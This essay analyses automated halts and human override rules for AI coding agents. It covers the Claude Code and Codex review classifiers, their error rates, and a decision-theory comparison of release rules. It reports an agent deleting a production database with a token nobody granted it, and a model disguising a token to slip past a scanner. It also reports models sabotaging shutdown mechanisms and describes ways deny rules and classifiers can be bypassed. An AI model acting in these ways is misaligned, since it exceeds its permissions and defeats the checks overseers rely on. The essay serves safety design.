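# Automated halts in AI systems: when humans should be able to override them

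## What an automated halt is and how it can be released

An automated halt is a stop that a machine triggers by itself. For example, a light curtain cuts the power to a press when a hand crosses the beam, and a hospital's ordering software rejects a prescription that conflicts with the patient's other drugs. A person then judges whether the halted action was dangerous, and the designer has to decide beforehand how much authority that person has over the halt. An override is a person's decision to let one halted action go ahead.

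The same design question now arises for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line, a file system or a web service. Through these tools, a model's output can change things as well as describe them. The model itself only emits a request. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, that the request becomes an action only when a surrounding program, which holds the passwords and keys, executes it. That program is ordinary software, so developers can add a check between the request and its execution.

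### The database case

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live ("production") database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. According to the account published by the hosting company, Railway (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent was trying to fix something unrelated, and nobody had told it to delete a database. It found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send Railway's server a command to delete a storage volume. The server accepted the token and ran the deletion immediately.

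TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that the server required no confirmation and that one call deleted the backups along with the live data. Abdelwahab gives a milder account, in which the backups only looked unavailable, Railway kept off-site copies, and the customer recovered all its data. The incident was not isolated, as Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour also lists an agent's attempted migrations against a production database.

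The PocketOS incident involved no automated halt, but adding a hypothetical one makes it a useful test case. A developer asks an agent to fix a fault in staging, and the agent sends a command that would delete the production volume. An automated check holds the command and shows the developer a message. That message may be the same in two very different situations. The agent may have confused production with staging, in which case the deletion would ruin the company, or the developer may have moved all the customers to a new database last week and want the old one deleted.

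### The four parts of a halt

Every halt has a trigger, something it stops, a safe state in which the system waits, and a rule about who may release it and how. Perez analyzes stops in general by asking what can be interrupted, who has the authority, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. His questions are mostly about starting a stop. An automated halt starts automatically, so much of the argument about authority is about who may release it.

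The trigger can be a fixed rule, such as "block any delete command aimed at a volume labelled production", or a classifier, a second model that estimates whether a command is destructive. A fixed rule is predictable but misses a mislabelled volume, while a classifier can take context into account but makes less predictable errors. Designers can combine them, as Anthropic does in its coding agent Claude Code, which applies the fixed rules before the classifier. A trigger can also respond to a series of steps. Perez describes agents that drift towards a violation through small, sensible-looking moves, and cites a monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori that caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. At PocketOS, the agent's use of a token that nobody had given it might have been such an early step.

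A halt can stop one command, the agent's whole session, or an entire service. If it stops only the command, the agent carries on and may try another route to the same result. Some products therefore restrict the agent further after repeated halts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a fallback to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Technical limits sometimes determine a halt's scope. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone. That stop came from a human order, but an automated halt that cannot tell one user or task from another would also have to stop them all.

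The safe state is the condition in which a halted system can wait without causing harm. For a deletion, this state is easy to find because the data stay where they are, and waiting takes some time and adds to the storage bill. It is harder to find for a migration, in which software converts a database from one structure to another. If a migration stops halfway, customers' bookings may fail while the developer is still reading the message. Perez gives the chemical plant as the classic example, because an abrupt stop there can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, and trained operators have to shut the plant down in sequence.

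A designer can sometimes create a safe state after the command as well as before it. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extends that window to commands sent directly to the server. A developer who wrongly releases a halt on a deletion then has two days to notice and undo it.

The system must verify the identity of anyone who tries to release a halt. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A halt that could be released on such evidence would offer no protection. The same is true of a halt the agent can release itself, which may well be possible when the agent operates the same terminal as the developer.

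### The last word, and five rules for giving it

Engineers have long asked whether the person or the machine should have the last word. The best-known version of the question is in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which builds on a ten-step scale from Sheridan's earlier work. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, prints a version of the scale. At the bottom, the machine offers no help. Further up, it carries out an action if the user approves; one step higher, it gives the user a limited time to veto; at the top, it acts without human intervention. The 2000 paper adds that one system can operate at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the database case, the check detects and blocks without human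 help, but the developer may still choose what happens next.

The scale describes one machine and one person, but the database case has two machines, an agent that acts and a check that blocks. The release rule determines whether a block stands when the person wants it lifted. Five rules, ranging from loose to strict, cover most designs.

Under a **free override**, the developer sees a warning that the command deletes a production volume and can run it anyway by pressing one key. If the old database is obsolete, the halt has only delayed the work by a few seconds. If the agent has confused production with staging, the developer will catch the mistake only by reading the warning.

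A **justified override** requires the developer to type a reason, such as "customers moved to new database last week", which the system records under their name. Someone who has to write that sentence may notice that it is false. But ordinary software cannot tell a good reason from random letters, so the rule works only to the extent that developers expect somebody to read the log.

With a **second-person override**, the request goes to someone else, such as a database administrator, who looks up the volume and approves or refuses. The administrator may know something the developer does not. The rule adds little if the administrator approves without checking, and it leaves the developer stuck if nobody answers at three in the morning.

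The next rule allows **release only by changing mode or configuration**. The message has no override button, so the developer has to open the settings, delete the blocking rule or switch the agent to a less restricted mode, and run the command again. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use this kind of halt. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, they deny the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, outright in their settings. Until somebody reverses the change, later deletions will run too, including unwanted ones.

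Finally, a non-overridable halt has **no release**. Nobody can allow the deletion from within the running system, so the developer with the obsolete database has to keep it or find someone who can remove it by other means.

The order reflects how much freedom the designer means to leave, which does not always match the effort required. For example, a developer with access to the settings file can edit it faster than a colleague can answer.

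Calling a halt "non-overridable" also requires saying who cannot override it and for how long. The storage service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can lock files against deletion in two modes. In governance mode, most users cannot delete a locked file, but users with a special permission can. In compliance mode, no user can, not even the root user, the login with full rights over the account. The two modes look the same to a developer without the special permission. Even the compliance lock lasts only for a retention period, which a user sets and may extend, according to AWS's documentation. Railway's workspace controls also depend on who the user is. Abdelwahab explains that administrators can disable certain actions for everyone below them, so members cannot override the restriction but administrators can change it.

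Users therefore cannot tell how strict a halt is from the message on the screen. If an administrator will change the rule within five minutes of a chat message, the developer in effect has a second-person override, which also leaves the rule switched off afterwards. A lock that nobody can shorten for a year is much stricter.

### Override, bypass and the stop button

An override releases one halted action and leaves the check in force, whereas a bypass turns the check off or avoids it. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) similarly distinguishes interventions, which change an automated process for one situation or a limited time, from emergency shutdowns, workarounds and lasting reconfiguration. He writes that the automated system takes over again when an intervention ends, so users cannot forget to switch it back.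 A configuration change does not end this way. Strictly speaking, the fourth release rule therefore allows a bypass approved by the designer rather than an override.

In the PocketOS case, the agent's command bypassed the halt, and nobody overrode it. The dashboard had a 48-hour window, but the command went through an older route that lacked it. A developer can also bypass a halt by pasting the blocked command into another terminal or starting the agent with its permission checks turned off. An override leaves a record of the halt and its release that an investigator can find, whereas a bypass may leave no evidence except the missing data. A strict release rule that is easy to bypass can therefore protect less than letting people override the halt freely.

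Agents may also work around a halt. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. He adds that the test situations were stylised and that the results show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. His conclusion that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter or circumvent holds in either case. For the database, this favours a check on the server, which every command must pass, over a check in the agent's own program, which another program with the same token would bypass.

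A stop button differs from an automated halt, although laws on stopping AI, including the EU AI Act, tend to refer to buttons. A machine with a stop button keeps running until someone presses the button. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. With an automated halt, the action stays stopped if nobody acts, which helps when the system has a safe state but is dangerous when it has none.

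Approval prompts differ from both because they ask for consent before an action runs, whether or not a check has found a problem with it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of them. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and should be approved.

### False stops, missed dangers and the price of each rule

Checks make two kinds of error. A false stop halts an action that was harmless or needed, and a missed danger is a harmful action that the check lets through. Classifiers in AI agents make both errors. The Decoder notes that Claude Code's classifier can pass a risky command when the context is ambiguous or block a harmless one. Tuning a check to miss fewer dangers usually causes more false stops. The FAA standard warns that when the dangerous event is rare, most alerts from even a very sensitive alarm will be false, and that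 users then ignore, mistrust or turn off the alarm.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose agents issue 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and a check catches nine of the ten while wrongly halting 1% of the harmless ones. Developers then see about 109 halts, about 100 of them false. If a stricter setting catches all ten but wrongly halts 5% of the harmless commands, developers see about 510 halts, of which roughly one in fifty is correct.

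The release rule applies only to the 109 commands that were halted, so it has no effect on the dangerous command that the first check missed. If developers could override each halt themselves in three seconds, all 109 would take less than six minutes. If each halt instead needed ten minutes of a colleague's attention, the total would be about eighteen hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless commands. But a developer who has pressed the same key to release a hundred harmless commands may well press it for the nine dangerous ones too.

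A designer therefore has to balance safety, accountability and operator workload. Harm can result when a needed action stays blocked as well as when somebody releases a dangerous one. Accountability means that others can later establish who released a halt and why, which takes more than a name in a log. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, includes the view that overseers are effective only if they have enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts and fitting intentions. On this view, the first two also go together with moral responsibility. If a developer releases a halt after seeing only the words "destructive command blocked", the log names someone who didn't have the facts to make the decision.

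Requiring a second person's consent can improve safety and accountability, but it takes other people's time. A free override saves that time and leaves less of a record. A non-overridable halt spares the operator the decision, but no false stop can be reversed while the rule stands, and responsibility shifts towards whoever wrote the rule. The developer with an obsolete database would have to keep paying to store a volume that nobody needs. A false stop halfway through a migration could prevent any customer from renting a car for a day.

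## The halts built into current AI agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that, by default, prompted the user for approval before running most risky commands. Users approved nearly all of these prompts, and many turned them off. Both companies have since added a second model that checks risky commands in the user's place and halts the ones it classifies as dangerous. The user may not have to deal with those halts either, because the agent can look for another way to do its task.

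Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026. Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default, with a few exceptions, according to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current product documentation.

### How Claude Code decides what to block

Auto mode runs each command through checks in a fixed order. It first applies rules written by the user or their company, which can allow a command, block it or force a prompt. Claude Code then lets through most actions that only read data and most edits to files in the project folder. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. The PocketOS deletion, a command sent to a remote server, would have gone to the classifier unless a rule had already covered it.

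A broad allow rule could make the classifier useless. A user who has allowed every Python command has in effect allowed every command, because a Python script can run any other command. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the command runs. If it flags the command, it examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so the classifier uses it only for the few commands that look suspicious.

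Anthropic deliberately limits the classifier's input mainly to the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one ("the user implicitly approved this earlier") could sway the verdict. It also removes command output, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. The restriction can also hide information the classifier needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

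When Anthropic tested adding the explanations and outputs, the classifier caught fewer of the real cases in which an agent had gone too far. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added selected facts to the classifier's input. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

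The default rules cover the database case fairly directly. They block production migrations. They also block an agent from deleting a stored resource that it did not create in the session, unless the user named that resource. A developer who asked for a fix in staging has not named the production volume, so the classifier should stop the confused agent. It should also stop an agent whose user wants the obsolete volume gone but has only asked it to "clean up", because under Anthropic's instructions anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised.

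### Why fewer false stops mean more missed dangers

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. It used real commands from its employees' sessions to measure false stops, and two sets of harmful commands to measure missed dangers.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real commands from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
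| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed dangers | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed dangers | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only commands that the first has flagged, so it can release commands but cannot add new blocks. Releasing a harmless command removes a false stop, but releasing a dangerous one adds to the dangers that the first stage missed.

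Suppose the first stage misses a share *m₁* of dangerous commands, and the second wrongly releases a share *m₂* of the dangerous ones it receives. Together they miss *m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂*, which is at least *m₁*. The second stage does reduce false stops, because a harmless command is stopped only if both stages wrongly stop it. If the first flags a share *f₁* of harmless commands and the second upholds a share *f₂* of those, the false-stop rate is *f₁ × f₂*. Anthropic's figures imply that the second stage released about 95% of the harmless commands it received and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

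Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous commands are. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, the first stage alone would halt about 849 harmless commands and catch nine dangerous ones. Both stages together would halt about 40 harmless commands and catch eight dangerous ones. One more dangerous command gets through, but about one halt in six is now correct, compared with one in ninety before, which matters if a person is going to review the halts.

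The 17% is a rough estimate, equivalent to about nine of 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangers that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned all prompts off, but arguably a step back for people who read every prompt carefully.

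Other tests produced lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. These rates depend heavily on how obvious the dangerous commands are, and none of them predicts the rate in a particular company's work.

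### Releasing a block in Claude Code

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. If the block was a mistake, the agent usually needs only one retry, and the session continues. The user sees a notification and can ignore it.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the prompts return until the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change either limit.

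When Claude Code runs without a user interface, there is no user to prompt. In Anthropic's original design, it ended such a run when it reached the limit. The current documentation describes a weaker response, in which the blocked command does not run but the agent keeps working. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying variations. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of five would succeed about 61% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier may well judge similar commands alike, but only the old rule limited the risk of repeated attempts.

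A user can release a blocked action by sending a message in the conversation that names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, because the message must also name the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. The developer with the obsolete database would have to write something like "delete the volume bookings-old". This takes more effort than pressing a key, and the developer must name the target but doesn't have to give a reason.

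Users can also override a block more quickly by opening Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions and approving one with a keystroke. Anthropic explains that the agent then receives a message permitting a retry. According to Anthropic's list of changes, since 30 October 2026 Claude Code has rejected such an approval if the user cannot read the whole command, even if only because the terminal window is too short. This ensures that the whole command is on the screen, but the user can still approve it without reading it.

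In auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before running certain deletions, including commands that would erase the user's home directory. The prompt appears in the terminal with a two-minute countdown, which the user can stop by pressing any key. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts in a session, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. Claude Code also blocks a command if Anthropic's server is reviewing the commands and returns no verdict on that one.

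### Hard denies

Some blocks stay in place no matter what the user writes. Anthropic calls them hard denies, and the built-in list contains one rule, which forbids sending code, secrets or other data to outside parties. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode and answer an ordinary prompt, or run the command personally. Once the user leaves auto mode, their own reading of the prompts replaces the classifier until someone switches back.

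Deleting a production database is not a hard deny by default, so a sufficiently specific message can lift the block. A company can add its own rule to the hard-deny list, and developers cannot remove that rule if the company sets it centrally. They can, however, replace the built-in list in their personal settings, which would remove even the rule against leaking data. If the company adds only an ordinary block, a developer can still override it with a personal exception.

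For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a central deny rule, which blocks the command before it reaches the classifier and which no user can override. However, these rules match the text of a command, and the same command can often be written in another way, which the rule may miss. In Anthropic's example, a rule that forces a prompt for commands beginning with `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing.

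### Codex Auto-review

Codex starts in a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent. By default, the agent has no network access and can usually change files only in its current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Commands within these limits run without review. The agent must request permission to cross the boundary, and Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user.

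The PocketOS deletion would have needed network access, so with the default settings it would have gone to the reviewer. A command that ruined files inside the workspace would not have gone to the reviewer, because the sandbox permits such commands.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, earlier commands with their outputs, and the exact request. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. The reviewer can therefore check where the name of a volume came from, but it also reads text that the agent or an attacker may have written to mislead it.

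If the reviewer refuses, Codex passes the reviewer's explanation to the agent and tells it to choose a materially safer alternative or to stop and ask the user. Codex also has a circuit breaker, which aborts the agent's current turn (its work on one user request) after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. An agent could avoid the first limit by mixing harmless requests with dangerous ones, because any review that does not end in refusal resets the count, but it would still reach the second if the reviewer refused one in five of the agent's requests.

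The user can override a refusal by typing `/approve` and choosing from up to ten recent refusals. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer receives the approval along with the retry. The reviewer can refuse again if its policy bars users from overruling that kind of refusal, and the user then cannot override it within Codex.

In the database case, a developer who approved deleting the old volume would get one attempt, and deleting another volume later would need a new review. The second review might catch a developer who had confused the two. But if the reviewer is wrong twice, the developer can only run the command elsewhere, change the reviewer's policy or turn Auto-review off. Companies can close some of these routes. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes central requirements that users cannot override, including one that keeps Codex inside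 the sandbox. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of OpenAI's announcements, mentions command rules, documented in November 2026, that require fresh approval from a person.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 agent actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

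In a larger evaluation, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, but some of those users may have approved something dangerous without reading it. The 0.9% that the reviewer refused are therefore an unknown mix of false stops and correct ones.

Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to measure how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions. It refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only attacks that run foreign code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer judged the missed cases not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. On another benchmark, MonitoringBench, the reviewer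 caught 96.1% of cases, but a case counted as caught if it refused any single action in the sequence.

OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these safety tests, so readers can't work out how precise the rates are. They also can't conclude that Auto-review misses fewer dangers than auto mode, because OpenAI's 9.7% comes from invented cases, Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones, and each company tested its own product.

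Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with every check switched off, so the gap between the products mostly reflects the models and not the halts. Comparing Codex with and without its restrictions is more useful for judging the halts. The success rate was 19.03% without restrictions and 5.83% with the sandbox and the reviewer, which together stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

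### A monitor that pauses the whole session

Auto mode and Auto-review both judge commands one at a time, though they take earlier commands into account. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model was trying to retrieve other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server when a scanner detected an access token in its code and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. It stated in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Claude Code's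 classifier receives neither the comments nor the reasoning, so it would have had to recognise the trick from the commands.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use and, among other changes, built a monitor that reviews a session as a whole for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

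This halt stops much more than one command. The main weakness of letting an agent carry on after a block is that it can try another route, and this halt prevents that. A false stop is therefore more disruptive, since a session meant to run overnight may wait until morning for somebody to release it. Pausing does not undo the steps the agent has already taken.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it took effect. OpenAI publishes no rates for false stops or missed dangers, but says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since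 tuned the system to interrupt less often.

### Release rules and records

As the companies describe them, none of these designs requires the user to give a reason for an override, and none sends the decision to a colleague by default. A central rule that only an administrator can change comes closest to requiring a second person's approval. OpenAI's sample rules for Codex include a written justification, but it is for always allowing a kind of command, not for overriding a particular halt.

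The products do keep records that an investigator could use to reconstruct some decisions. Claude Code lists blocked commands, and a company can attach a program that records the exact input each time something is denied. An approval given in the conversation should also appear in the session transcript, which Claude Code stores on the user's machine. Codex also keeps its review transcripts locally, and it can export users' prompts, approval decisions and command results to a company's central log. A central log is more useful for accountability because the person under investigation does not control the only copy.

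| Halt | How a user can release it | Place among the release rules | What the product logs, and what its developer leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary block | Approve it from a list, or name the action and its target in a message | Free override from the list; the message takes more effort but needs no reason | Logs the blocked command. Anthropic mentions no recorded reason for an approval. |
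| Claude Code, deletion of a critical folder | Approve the prompt, which in auto mode expires after two minutes unless the user presses a key | Free override, with refusal if nobody answers | Anthropic does not describe a separate record of the answer. |
| Claude Code, hard deny | Leave auto mode and answer a prompt, or run the command personally | Release only by changing mode or configuration | Logs the blocked command. A command that the user runs in another terminal falls outside this record. |
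| Claude Code, central deny rule | No release for the user; an administrator can change the rule | No release for the user, configuration change for the administrator | Anthropic does not say whether an administrator must record a reason for the change. |
| Codex Auto-review | Approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer may refuse again | Free override for some refusals, no direct release for others | Keeps review transcripts and can export approval decisions. OpenAI mentions no required reason. |
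| OpenAI's session monitor | Examine the session and let it continue | Free override after a pause, as far as OpenAI describes it | Lets users view the monitor's interventions. OpenAI does not say whether it logs the user's decision or asks for a reason. |

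## Decision theory: when an override helps and when it hurts

An override lets people correct a check's false stops, but it also lets them release dangerous actions the check rightly stopped. Which effect is larger depends on how often people do each and how much harm each mistake does. The release rules can be compared with a short formula that uses these frequencies and harms.

### The cost of a halt with and without an override

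Take one action that a check has halted, and let

- *q* be the share of halted actions that are harmful,
- *L* the loss if a harmful action runs,
- *D* the cost of blocking a harmless action,
- *h* the share of harmful halted actions that a person wrongly releases,
- *b* the share of harmless halted actions that a person rightly releases, and
- *w* the cost of the person's review.

A halt that humans cannot override causes a loss of *D* when the action was harmless and no loss when it was harmful, because the harmful action never runs. The average loss per halt is therefore *(1 − q)D*.

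With an override, people wrongly release a harmful action in a share *qh* of all halts and lose *L* each time. They leave a harmless action blocked in a share *(1 − q)(1 − b)* and lose *D* each time. Every review also costs *w*, so the average cost is

*qhL + (1 − q)(1 − b)D + w*

The override is cheaper than the non-overridable halt when

*(1 − q)bD > qhL + w*

The left side is what people save by correcting false stops, and the right side is the harm they let through plus the time they spend. The formula leaves out dangers that the check misses because no release rule affects them.

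If reviews cost nothing, the condition becomes *L/D < ((1 − q)/q) × (b/h)*, where *(1 − q)/q* is the number of false stops for every correct one and *b/h* is how many times more likely people are to release a harmless action than a harmful one. A developer who presses the key without reading releases both equally often, so *b = h*. The average cost then lies between the cost of blocking every halted action and the cost of running them all, so the override can't beat the better of those two policies. The company could adopt that policy directly and save the developer's time.

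A perfect reviewer releases every harmless action and no harmful one, so the only remaining cost is that of the review, *w*. Even this override is worse than having no override if *w* exceeds *(1 − q)D*.

### A worked example

If one command in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the check halts 0.83 harmful and about 4.0 harmless commands per 1,000 at auto mode's published error rates (17% missed dangers and 0.4% false stops). The harmful share of halted commands, *q*, is then about 0.17. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured the two error rates on different sets of commands and does not say how common harmful commands are.

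The 86.4% in the table comes from an experiment on people judging agent commands. All the other values of *h*, *b* and *w* for the two overrides are assumptions.

| | Free override | Justified override | Non-overridable halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions wrongly released (*h*) | 0.864 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Harmless actions rightly released (*b*) | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cost of a review (*w*) | 0 | 0.05*D* | 0 |
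| Average cost per halt | 0.149*L* + 0.041*D* | 0.069*L* + 0.216*D* | 0.828*D* |

Of these three rules, the free override has the lowest expected loss when *L/D* is below about 2.2, the justified override when it is between about 2.2 and 8.9, and the non-overridable halt when it is higher. For example, if a wrong release does five times as much harm as a false stop, the expected loss per halt is 0.78*D* with the free override, 0.56*D* with the justified override and 0.83*D* with the non-overridable halt.

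The company could also remove the halt and let every action run, for an average loss of *qL* per action that would have been halted. This is lower than the average loss with the free override while *L/D* is below about 1.8, so the free override is the best of the four options only when *L/D* is between 1.8 and 2.2. The range is narrow because people release 86% of dangerous actions, which leaves little added protection, and they nearly offset that benefit by leaving 5% of harmless actions blocked.

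The same formula applies to an override by a second person, but *w* is larger. Suppose that *L/D* is 10, that the loss from a colleague's review is 0.2*D*, and that the colleague releases 80% of harmless actions. The override then does better than a halt that no one can override only if the colleague releases fewer than about 27% of harmful actions.

In the database case, *L/D* varies widely. If the developer has to wait a day to delete the obsolete volume, *D* is a day's storage bill, while *L* could be the loss of the whole company. That ratio is far above 8.9 and favours a non-overridable halt. A 48-hour undo window reduces *L* to the loss from a short outage, which may be enough to justify an override. If the halt has interrupted a migration and nobody can book a car, *D* may be as large as *L*.

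*D* also depends on whether the agent has another way to do the task. When the agent only has to retry once after a false stop, as is usually the case in Claude Code, *D* is tiny and a strict rule does little harm. *D* is much larger when the user needs the particular action that the check has blocked. A company can therefore choose a different rule for each kind of halt instead of using one average value of *D*.

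### How the result changes with the harmful share

The thresholds depend heavily on *q*. The table keeps the same assumptions about people and varies only the check and the share of harmful commands.

| Harmful commands (assumed) | Check | *q* | Free override cheapest below *L/D* of | Non-overridable halt cheapest above *L/D* of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Both stages | 0.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
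| 1 in 1,000 | Both stages | 0.17 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Both stages | 0.02 | 21 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | First stage alone | 0.01 | 39 | 170 |

If harmful commands are ten times rarer, almost every halt is a false stop, and a wrong release has to do about ten times as much harm before the non-overridable halt becomes the rule with the lowest expected loss. In the last row, the first stage misses fewer dangers, but its many false stops make it less suited to making the final decision.

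The uncertainty in the 17% figure matters much less, because *q* only moves between 0.19 and 0.15 across the figure's whole confidence interval. A company that wants to use the formula should therefore start by estimating how often its agents attempt something harmful.

The table probably overstates the benefit of overrides when *q* is low, because it holds *h* constant even though frequent false alarms would make people less careful. If the share of wrong releases in the third row rose from 40% to 80%, the upper threshold would fall from 90 to about 45. Conversely, a company that reduces false alarms may also get more careful reviews.

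### When users bypass a non-overridable halt

The comparison so far assumes that nobody gets around a non-overridable halt. At *L/D* = 10, the loss is about 0.83*D* with that halt and about 0.90*D* with the justified override, so the stricter rule is better by less than 0.08*D*.

If some users bypass the halt by pasting the command into another terminal without rechecking it, every action they bypass the halt for runs, with an average loss of 1.72*D*. Each bypass adds 0.89*D* to the loss, so the non-overridable halt loses its advantage once users bypass more than about 8.5% of halts. If they check the command as well as people do under a free override, this threshold rises only to about 11%.

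A higher *L/D* raises the limit on bypassing, to about 29% at *L/D* = 20 and 38% at 100. As *L/D* grows further, the limit approaches 40%, the assumed share of wrong releases under the justified override. When losses are that large, false stops hardly matter, and the better rule is the one that lets fewer harmful actions run.

These figures count only the action that prompted the bypass. A user who turns the check off also loses its protection for later commands. Over the next 1,000 commands at *L/D* = 10, the check would have prevented harm worth 8.3*D* and caused false stops worth 4*D*. The net loss of 4.3*D* cancels the stricter rule's gain from nearly sixty halts.

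### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot designed to serve its user's preferences should let the user decide. The robot is considering an action whose value to the user, *U*, it can only estimate. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or press the off switch.

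A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, because the decision gives the robot information about *U*. If the human decided at random, waiting would have no advantage.

The model applies directly to a halted action. Running the action is worth *D* with probability *1 − q* and *−L* with probability *q*. Asking a rational human therefore adds the smaller of *(1 − q)D* and *qL*. At *L/D* = 10, asking is worth 0.83*D*, so no one should pay more than that for a perfect review.

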